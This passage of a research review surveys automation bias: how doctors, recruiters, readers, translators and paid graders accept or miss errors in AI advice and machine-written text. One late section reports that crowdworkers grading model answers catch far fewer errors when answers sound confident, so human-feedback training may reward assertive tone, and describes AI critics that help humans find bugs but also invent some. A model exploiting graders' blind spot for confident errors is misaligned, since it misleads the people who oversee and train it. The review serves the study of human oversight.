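A larger study in 2026 helps reconcile these results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Among the public, explanations from a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu's explanation is that experts can check the AI's reasons against what they already know, whereas novices treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

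However, the doctors became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. This matters for editing because an editor who receives a finished machine-written article always sees the machine's answer first.

### Recruiters with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested whether a better AI can lead to worse decisions. He first set out a mathematical model in which people have less reason to make an effort as an AI's quality rises. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, and gave some recruiters a better AI than others.

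The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability. The applications drew on data from an international test of adult skills, according to the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. The applicants' real scores were therefore the correct answers, which the recruiters could not easily see.

Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with the weaker one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, tended to follow the AI's recommendations blindly and did not improve during the experiment. Recruiters with the weaker AI were more critical of it and got better at working with it.

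The low-prevalence effect alone seemed too weak to produce this kind of reversal. The recruiters could decide how hard to work, whereas volunteers searching for tools among toys had to answer on every display. An editor with a queue of machine-written articles is more like the recruiters. But this was one experiment with one task, and comparing a better AI with a weaker one can't show how much the recruiters would have relied on equally good advice from a person.

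Under the checking rule, a recruiter can reasonably put in less effort. This becomes a problem when the recruiter has useful knowledge that the AI lacks, or when an employer relies on the recruiter to catch the AI's mistakes.

### When the adviser is a person

A few experiments keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. They give much less support to the idea that people have a special trust in machines.

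In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received six accurate pieces of advice and two inaccurate ones.

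Inaccurate advice led to much worse diagnoses, and the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all of the wrong advice.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. An editor could similarly complain that AI is unreliable and still approve its mistakes as often as a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing any diagnosis first may lead doctors to look for evidence that fits it. Their experiment did not include a group of doctors who received no advice, so it cannot measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

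Research on public officials has produced similar results. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands. Participants considered three teachers and saw a numerical prediction for each, from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments found that people were more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The differences in the first two were small and not statistically significant, and in the third, which used civil servants, people were less likely to follow the algorithm.

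Whether people over-trust or distrust AI may depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so military officers might behave differently. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could lead a wary person to over-trust it, at least for a while.

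In roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion, according to Medical Economics, people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. The effect is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts. These studies often measure something different from the mammography studies, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. People who have already made a judgement may resent an algorithm that disagrees, while those who have not may find it easier to accept its answer than to work out their own.

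This evidence suggests that when people miss errors in machine-written text, it is probably less because they believe machines are accurate than because they tend to accept whatever is on the page. It doesn't suggest that they miss fewer errors. A fair test would also have to give editors the same faulty article under a human byline.

### What makes people check less

Experience usually protects people from wrong advice, but not always. It reduced the harm from such advice in the studies by Dratsch and colleagues and Xu's team, and radiologists resisted it better than less specialised doctors in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. In a later study by Mosier's group, however, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This may be because knowing a subject helps people recognise a wrong answer when they check it, while years of using a reliable system teach them that they seldom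 need to check. An experienced editor could therefore be better at recognising errors but less likely to look for them.

Working with another person may not reduce automation bias much. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the computer had no effect either. Explaining the two kinds of error to participants beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. A second editor who works from the same screen with the same assumptions may therefore catch fewer errors than a publisher expects.

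Goddard and colleagues list heavy workload and time pressure among the conditions that increase reliance on automated advice. This fits the reviews of complacency, but an aid does not necessarily free up attention for other work. In Skitka's first experiment, the students with the aid checked less than the others, but they were no better at the joystick task and found the session just as difficult.

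The difficulty of checking probably matters more. Participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* and related experiments who did less to verify the software's advice made more commission errors. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI tools that pre-select job applicants, also found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the recommendations. These results don't prove that making checks easier would solve the problem, since careful people may both check more and decide better. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to confirm.

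Sánchez suggests a possible reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a spot that software has marked on a scan by looking at it, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. The idea is untested, but it applies easily to text. An editor can compare a quotation with a transcript in seconds, but may have to read the whole source to check whether a summary has left out something important.

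A sense of responsibility also seems linked to better checking. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, discusses automation bias among the risks to human autonomy and describes the evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it as early. That description fits the research on language models, where the main trials are small and often lack an unaided group. The evidence on older kinds of automation is much stronger, and the comparison of 41% with 3% remains its clearest result. But Skitka's students could confirm every instruction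 by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, and editors checking machine-written articles seldom have such an easy, reliable check.

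## Do readers believe machine-written text? Experiments and surveys

In many studies, readers who learned that a machine wrote an article usually rated its accuracy the same or slightly lower. They would have rated it higher if they assumed that machine-written text was free of errors. However, people who ask a language model for help with a problem often accept its answer even when it is wrong. Both can be true because people can give a text a low rating without making the effort to check it.

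### Hiding the author or changing the label

Experiments with readers use two main designs. In the first, some people read and rate an article by a journalist and others read and rate one by a machine, without being told who wrote it. Any difference in the ratings must come from the texts. In the second, everyone reads and rates the same article, but the researchers tell some people that a journalist wrote it and others that a machine did. Any difference must come from what people think of the supposed author.

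The machine heuristic implies that readers trust a text more when they believe a machine wrote it. Researchers can test this only by changing the label that says who wrote the text. Without a label, people who strongly distrust machines may still rate a machine-written article as highly as a journalist's because they do not realise a machine wrote it. Studies that hide the author instead test whether readers can tell from the prose that they should be careful.

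*Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment that varied both the real and the declared author of sports and finance stories, so some people read a computer's story under a journalist's byline. Other studies give people different texts with truthful labels. This is closer to ordinary reading, but it can't show whether the text or the label caused a difference in readers' responses.

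### News written from templates

Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants. The studies appeared between 2017 and 2020 and mostly used sports, finance and election stories, so they are evidence about template-written news, not about language models. The results are in Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two average ratings in standard deviations:

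d = (average rating of human-written news − average rating of automated news) / standard deviation

A positive d means that people preferred the human version.

| Rating | All comparisons | Same text, different label | Different text, author hidden | Different text, truthful label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Readability | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

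The overall effect on credibility was zero because two opposite results cancelled out. When only the label changed, people rated articles as more credible if they thought a human had written them, which Graefe and Bohlken take as evidence against the machine heuristic. In the studies with truthful labels, people found the automated articles more credible.

When people weren't told who or what wrote the articles, they found the automated ones much harder to read than the human-written ones but just as credible. They apparently didn't treat clumsy writing as a sign that the facts might be wrong.

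The readability figures are hard to believe. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 2.8 means that a random reader of a human-written article would give it a higher rating than a random reader of an automated article would give theirs about 98% of the time. Differences of opinion are rarely that large. Only five of the studies measured readability, and Graefe and Bohlken suspect that the human-written articles in some comparisons were simply better.

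*The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang's later meta-analysis of 30 experiments, found that attributing news to a machine slightly reduced its credibility. This agrees with the label results in the table, although the effect was smaller.

Frank Waddell of the University of Florida ran several of the label experiments. The university's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* describes one in which 129 people read the same report on a 2016 election poll, with the byline "Kelly Richards, Reporter" or "Automated Insights, Robot Reporter". People found the report less credible and less newsworthy when it carried the robot byline. Waddell suggested that readers may expect automated news to be "error-free" and feel disappointed by what they read. If so, readers do apply the machine heuristic, but it lowers their opinion of automated news. A second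 experiment, with 182 people, pointed to a simpler explanation, that readers regard news writing as a human's job.

Waddell later credited an article to a journalist, to a machine or to both. Readers considered the article credited to both the least biased and the most credible, according to the University of Florida's *AI Research Shows Automated Journalism More Trusted When Paired With Human Touch*. Crediting a human may therefore reassure readers whether or not that person checked the text carefully.

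Waddell's largest experiment, reported in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (2025), suggests that many readers don't notice the byline. It gave 820 Americans a weather or stock-market report with the byline "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some participants first saw a notice about who had written it. Only about half of those who didn't see the notice could name the type of author afterwards, and the byline made no difference to how credible they found the report. Nearly everyone who saw the notice remembered the type of author, and this group found the report more credible when the byline was human. Across both groups, average credibility was 5.24 out of 7 for the human and 5.04 for the algorithm. The ratings for accuracy alone were 5.13 and 5.03, which was not a statistically significant difference.

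Waddell also asked people whether a story by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias". Average agreement was 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they tended to disagree. This is unusually direct evidence against the machine heuristic, but it concerns only bias, and an impartial story can still contain factual errors.

Some results do support the heuristic. Waddell cites a study by Liu and Wei in which people found supposedly automated news more objective, though less expert. Altay and Gilardi (2024) note in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that Dutch participants who were not journalists tended to prefer the computer's byline in van der Kaa and Krahmer's experiment.

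### Labels in the age of language models

More recent experiments have mostly found that an AI label makes people slightly more sceptical. Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, showed about 4,000 Americans real-world headlines, half true and half false, and attributed them to a human or an AI reporter. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings on a four-point scale by 0.076 in the first experiment and by 0.145 in the second, where everyone saw both labels and could compare them. These drops are only about 2.5% and 5% of the scale's range. The paper describes them as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, but its tables give them in points on the scale.

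Ratings fell by similar amounts for true and false headlines. The label seems to have made people more doubtful without making them better at telling the two apart, which signal detection theory would describe as a change in criterion but not in sensitivity.

Altay and Gilardi found a similarly small effect in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants either rated each headline's accuracy, from "Certainly False" to "Certainly True", or said how likely they were to share it. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33.

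Some people in the second experiment got an explanation of the label. They were less willing to believe a headline if they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not if they learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. People who got no explanation reacted as if AI had done everything. A newspaper that uses AI only to shorten its reporters' stories could therefore lose some trust by using a vague label.

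When the headlines had no labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human originals. Research on AI-generated misinformation shows a similar trend. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis with 33,801 participants in which newer studies reported higher perceived accuracy and credibility for AI-generated text. Readers may believe false machine-written text because it is convincing, even if they have no special trust in machines.

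A label can also change what people think of a publisher without changing what they think of the article. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed 1,483 Americans a real AI-generated article about the film *Barbie*, an international summit or a criminal investigation. People who saw an AI label rated the news organisation's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, while those who saw no label rated it at 5.9. Both groups rated the article as equally accurate and fair. The loss of trust mostly disappeared when the article listed its sources, though such a list could reassure readers even if they never opened a source.

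Most of these studies recruited volunteers from online panels, who may not be typical. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, therefore used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of its range. It also reduced interest in the policy but not support for it.

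Hedrih's 2026 report, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes a similar result. More than 1,500 Americans read public policy messages labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of the label, although most people believed the label.

In an experiment with science posts on social media, AI labels made true claims less credible and false claims more credible, according to the press release *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026). Longoni and colleagues instead found that belief fell for both true and false claims, so the newer result needs replication. If it holds up, a label could make readers worse at spotting errors.

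Readers may suspect AI even when an article carries no AI label. Labroots (2024) reports an experiment in which readers took the byline "written by a staff writer" to mean that AI had written at least part of the article, apparently because the byline named no human. If many people in a control group already suspect AI, the experiment will understate the effect of an AI label.

### Accepting an AI's wrong answers

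People behave differently when they use AI to answer a question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The third experiment repeated the test with and without payment for correct answers and immediate feedback.

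| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people consulted the chatbot about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning altogether.

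The chatbot's wrong advice had a serious effect, but a much smaller one than the 79.8% figure suggests. Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The group without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, while the group with the chatbot got 68.5% wrong when it gave wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore added about 14 errors per 100 puzzles. If it affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, it added about 27 errors for every 100 times they did so.

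Having the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly if they had received more wrong answers. For an editor, this confidence could be worse than the errors themselves, since a confident editor sees less reason to check.

People became more careful when they could see the chatbot's mistakes. In the third experiment, payment and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they seem to have become more selective rather than less trusting overall. Wang and colleagues note that algorithm aversion tends to occur when people have an algorithm's past errors in mind. In this experiment, people learned of errors one at a time through feedback, and they kept using the chatbot.

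Even so, people did worse when the AI was wrong than when they worked alone. Their accuracy was about 19 points lower with payment and feedback, and about 12 points lower without them. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but it gives no sign that careful people were immune to the AI's errors.

The experiments can't isolate trust in machines because no group received the same answers from a person. People who answered wrongly may also have read the explanation and found it convincing, rather than accepting the answer without thinking. But belief played some part, as people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

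A similar problem arises when AI does the checking. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. But when it wrongly called a true headline false, people became less likely to believe the headline. An editor who uses one model to check an article written by another could remove a correct sentence because the checking model wrongly flagged it.

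### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, most people are wary of AI-written news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, in which 19% were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news that humans and AI had produced together. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) reports a 2023 Swiss survey in which 29% were willing to read news generated entirely by AI, compared with 55% for news made with AI's help and 84% for news made without it.

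Being comfortable with AI-written news, or willing to read it, is not the same as believing it is accurate. A person might avoid AI-written news because it threatens journalists' jobs, and one participant in Toff and Simon's experiment said that publishers should "pay actual human beings for the work". The title of the Swiss paper also warns against treating reluctance as a judgement about quality.

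Toff and Simon asked participants whether AI writes news articles better or worse than humans do. About 40% said worse, 33% about the same and 11% better. Altay and Gilardi found that people generally did not trust AI to write accurate articles. These findings are strong evidence against the idea that most readers consider machine-written news free of errors. But they don't show how many errors readers expect in a particular article, or whether readers would look for them.

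### Distrust without checking

An AI label can make readers trust a text less without leading them to check it, because a small change in belief may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose that checking a claim takes effort the reader values at 50 cents and would catch 80% of errors, and that avoiding a false belief is worth $2. The reader should then check only if the chance of an error is above 0.5 / (0.8 × 2), or about 31%. If an AI label raises the reader's estimate of that chance from 10% to 15%, the reader will rate the article lower but still not check it.

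Readers may not see a label telling them that a text is AI-generated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* also notes that people seldom recognise such text without cues or experience.

Credibility ratings are a poor measure of whether readers catch errors, because a reader who rates every article low may still miss every mistake. A better test would give readers the same article, with errors planted in it, under either a human or a machine byline, ask them to mark the errors, and record who opened the source.

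Very few studies test whether ordinary readers notice errors in machine-written news. Longoni and colleagues, and Altay and Gilardi, came close by including false headlines, but recognising a false story is different from noticing one wrong date in an otherwise accurate article. Shaw and Nave counted actual mistakes, but in puzzles rather than news.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI labels in social media, cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight led more readers to check the sources. The same disclosures reduced trust and subscriptions, even though people said they preferred the extra detail. Publishers that use such disclosures to encourage checking may therefore lose some readers.

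## Experiments in which people edit, approve or grade machine-written text

Researchers have planted errors in machine-written text and asked doctors, translators and programmers to check it. The doctors' task is the most like an editor's. Many American patients write to their doctors through an online patient portal, and some health systems now use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor can send a draft unchanged, edit it or write a new reply.

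### Doctors approving AI drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

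At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One doctor corrected all four errors, and each of the others sent at least one reply with an error still in it.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded those doctors as active reviewers, even though their patients would have received the same bad advice.

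Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use. The belief and the behaviour therefore occurred together in this experiment. But nearly all the doctors expressed trust and nearly all missed something, so we can't tell from the survey whether the more trusting doctors missed more.

Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But the rarity of errors alone is unlikely to explain the result. More than one draft in five was wrong, and the volunteers who searched for tools among toys missed a far smaller share even when the tools were rarer than the wrong drafts. The errors may also have been hard to spot. To catch the one about the blood clot, a doctor had to notice that a warning was missing from a reply that otherwise read well.

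The experiment had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies or reviewed a nurse's drafts. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot without any AI, so automation bias may not account for the full 65%. The sample was also small, and no real patient depended on the answers.

Doctors in real clinics seem more selective about the drafts they use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including several live pilots. In three of the pilots, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, although the share later rose to 36% in one. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

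This is somewhat reassuring, because a doctor who ignores a bad draft can't send its mistakes, but it doesn't show that doctors catch the errors in the drafts they use. Hu and colleagues also describe a simulation in cancer care in which about 7% of unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors used 100 such drafts and caught 35% of the dangerous ones, four or five dangerous drafts would still reach patients. This calculation is only an illustration, since the two percentages come from simulations that involved different kinds of error.

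### Editing human and AI abstracts

Everyone in the doctors' experiment reviewed machine-written text. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, compared it with human-written text, although they didn't plant any errors. They took 45 recent computer science papers and had the language model GPT-4o write a new abstract for each. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to edit three abstracts each. Excerpts from the paper appeared beside each abstract, so the editors could check the abstract against them.

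Some editors received the published, human-written abstracts, and others received the AI's versions. Within each group, some learned whether a human or an AI had written the abstracts, and the rest did not. The researchers picked one of each editor's three abstracts at random. Each editor earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted that abstract.

Hazra and colleagues measured editing by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

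| Abstract | Average edit distance | Share that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When the source was hidden, editors changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts than in the human ones, so a label can't have caused the difference. They rated the AI's abstracts more readable, at 73 out of 100 on average against 68 for the human ones, and editors who found an abstract more readable changed it less. They were also more confident in their edits to the AI's abstracts, apparently because they found them more readable.

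People edited an abstract less when they were told that a human had written it, perhaps out of respect for the expert. They also edited slightly less when they were told that an AI had written it, but that drop was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that disclosure led to more editing of AI abstracts contradicts its own averages.

Trust in machines alone does not explain these results. When the source was hidden, people who trusted AI more, or used it more often, did not edit its abstracts any less than others did. Editors with doctorates reversed the general pattern and changed the AI's abstracts more than the human ones. Experience may have helped them see weaknesses that other editors took for good writing.

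The revised AI abstracts were not reliably better or worse than the revised human ones. The reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published original without knowing whether an AI had written the text before it was edited. Acceptance rates ranged from 71% to 77%, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. More heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted. But the reviewers did not rate the AI's unedited abstracts, so it is unclear how much the editing improved them.

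People edited the AI's abstracts less, but this doesn't show that they missed more errors in them, because the AI's abstracts may have needed less work. Edit distance is also a poor measure of a change's importance. Changing "can" to "cannot" takes three characters and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while polishing a dull opening might take 300. An editor who polished the opening but missed the missing "not" would score a hundred times higher than one who only added the "not".

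### Translators correcting machine translation

Experiments with translators come closer to measuring missed errors, because every translated sentence has an original to compare it with. Many translators regularly correct machine translations, a job they call post-editing.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Half worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The text came in 413 short segments, with the English beside the translation. The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the translated text, for example by reversing the meaning of a verb, swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym.

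Six of the translators worked without any extra help, and they corrected 44% of the planted errors. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

- All six fixed a passage that added something the original did not contain.
- Four corrected a wrong number, and three restored a missing negation.
- Only one noticed that two numbers had changed places.
- None caught three of the corrupted acronyms.

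These professionals had the source next to the text and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Having the source on screen may well help, as Skitka's work suggested, but it clearly isn't enough. Swapped numbers are easy to confirm once someone suspects them, but the sentence looks normal, so a reader has little reason to check.

The other 18 translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong, and they corrected between 60% and 63% of the planted errors, though most of them said the highlights had not influenced their editing. Highlights can draw attention away from text they don't mark. One highlighting program failed to mark the added passage in either language, and only half of the translators who used it fixed that error, compared with all six who had no highlights. This looks like an omission error, but the same program also missed two of the corrupted acronyms in both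 languages, and its users did better on both than the translators without highlights. With only six people in each group, both results are weak evidence.

Sarti and colleagues also had other translators mark the ordinary errors in a sample of 148 segments, before and after editing. In the Italian texts that translators edited without highlights, the number of serious readability problems fell from 17 to 5 on average, while serious mistranslations fell only from 21 to 10. In Dutch, serious mistranslations fell from 25 to 18. The Italian translators seem to have been better at fixing sentences that read badly than sentences that read well but meant the wrong thing. The counts are small, and those after editing include any new errors the translators introduced.

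Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied only errors that translation systems had made themselves. Three commercial systems translated abstracts about language technology from English into French. A group of 16 experts in language technology and a group of four people with a background in translation or linguistics then corrected the translations. The researchers examined the 24 translations that both groups had edited.

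| What happened to the machine's errors | Translation group | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
| Left alone | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |

The experts did much better, but the researchers had encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own publications, so many of them presumably knew what each sentence was supposed to say. That advantage is unusual, but reporters who check AI versions of their own stories also have it, and it was not enough for those at *The Sacramento Bee*.

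People left some errors alone on purpose, since many were minor and translators often learn to make only the changes that a text needs. The translation group had just four people, so one careless editor could also have a large effect on the result. All of the critical errors that remained after editing came from a single text edited by one member of that group. The translation group also introduced 26 new errors into correct passages, and the experts introduced 33.

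Translators might miss just as many errors in a colleague's work, so none of these findings show that they trust machines too much. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) offers a partial comparison. Ten specialist translators edited documents that alternated between machine and professional human translations, without knowing which was which. On average, they changed the machine translations slightly more, though for German into Italian the difference was not statistically significant. A large number of corrections to a machine's text is therefore weak evidence about the machine unless someone has also counted the corrections to human work.

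The translators did not know where each passage came from, so their beliefs about machines could not have had much influence. The paper suggests an experiment that varies what translators believe about a passage's origin.

None of these experiments measured how many errors journalists or copy editors catch in AI-written text. Translators are probably the closest substitute, since they also have to compare a fluent text with its source. An editor's job may be harder because a news story can draw on several interviews and documents, without a matching source sentence for each sentence in the story, and some of the sources may be in a reporter's notebook. But an editor who knows the subject may spot a false claim without looking anything up.

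### How people's ratings train language models

AI companies also pay people to grade what their models write. Unlike editors, these graders don't usually correct the text. The companies use the ratings to train the models, so an error that a grader misses can affect many later texts.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes several answers to the same request, and people rate or rank them. The company uses these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. The company then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If people miss a certain kind of error, the reward model is unlikely to learn to penalise it.

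Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They asked several language models to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. The models wrote a third set of answers without any instruction about tone.

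Crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, then marked the errors in each answer. They had instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers to estimate how many really contained errors. The table leaves out answers in which a model refused the request.

| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
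|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in the cautious answers, 21% in the ordinary ones and 9% in the confident ones. These estimates are rough because the researchers checked only a sample and, as they acknowledged, their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. They also combined several crowdworkers' judgements, so the majority could outvote a worker who had noticed an error.

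When the researchers tested the crowdworkers by including answers to a different request, the workers rated those answers lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But under the checking rule, they had little reason to look up facts. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and the typical worker made more than £13 an hour, or less than three minutes per pair. Because they were paid by the task, looking things up on Wikipedia would have lowered their hourly earnings, while any error they missed would affect someone else.

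A simple calculation shows how this could affect training. Suppose that graders take two points off an answer when they notice a factual error. The average penalty for an error is then

average penalty = detection rate × 2

At the highest detection rates consistent with the table, a cautious answer loses about 1.1 points for an error and a confident one only 0.2. Training on these ratings would therefore favour a confident tone even if the graders gave no extra credit for it. They may have given some, since answers that sounded more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assertive.

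Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training a model with human feedback makes it sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained this way, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

The experiment doesn't show that people trust machines more than human writers either, because all the answers came from language models and only the tone changed. A confident human writer might have fooled the crowdworkers just as easily. For editors, the tone of a machine-written text may still be a poor guide to its accuracy.

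### Programmers and AI critics

Graders who take their time can also miss errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this at OpenAI with code that ChatGPT had written in the programming language Python. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Other programmers from the same pool then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

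The researchers compared these reviewers with two AI systems, ordinary ChatGPT and a version called CriticGPT that they had trained to find problems in code. Both systems caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the programmers did, even though the people who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

A failure to check is an unlikely explanation for these misses, since 50 minutes is a long time to spend on one answer. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the programmers wrote shorter reviews and raised fewer problems. They also thought some programmers didn't know the relevant software libraries and some bugs were very hard to find. People found the planted bugs harder to spot than a set of natural bugs that earlier graders had caught, so the programmers would probably do better on ordinary mistakes.

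CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human graders had rated "flawless". This does not show what share of all errors the graders had missed.

The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the AI did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted the AI's comments but less often added new ones, perhaps because there was little left to find, or because people given a list of problems tend to judge the list instead of looking for others.

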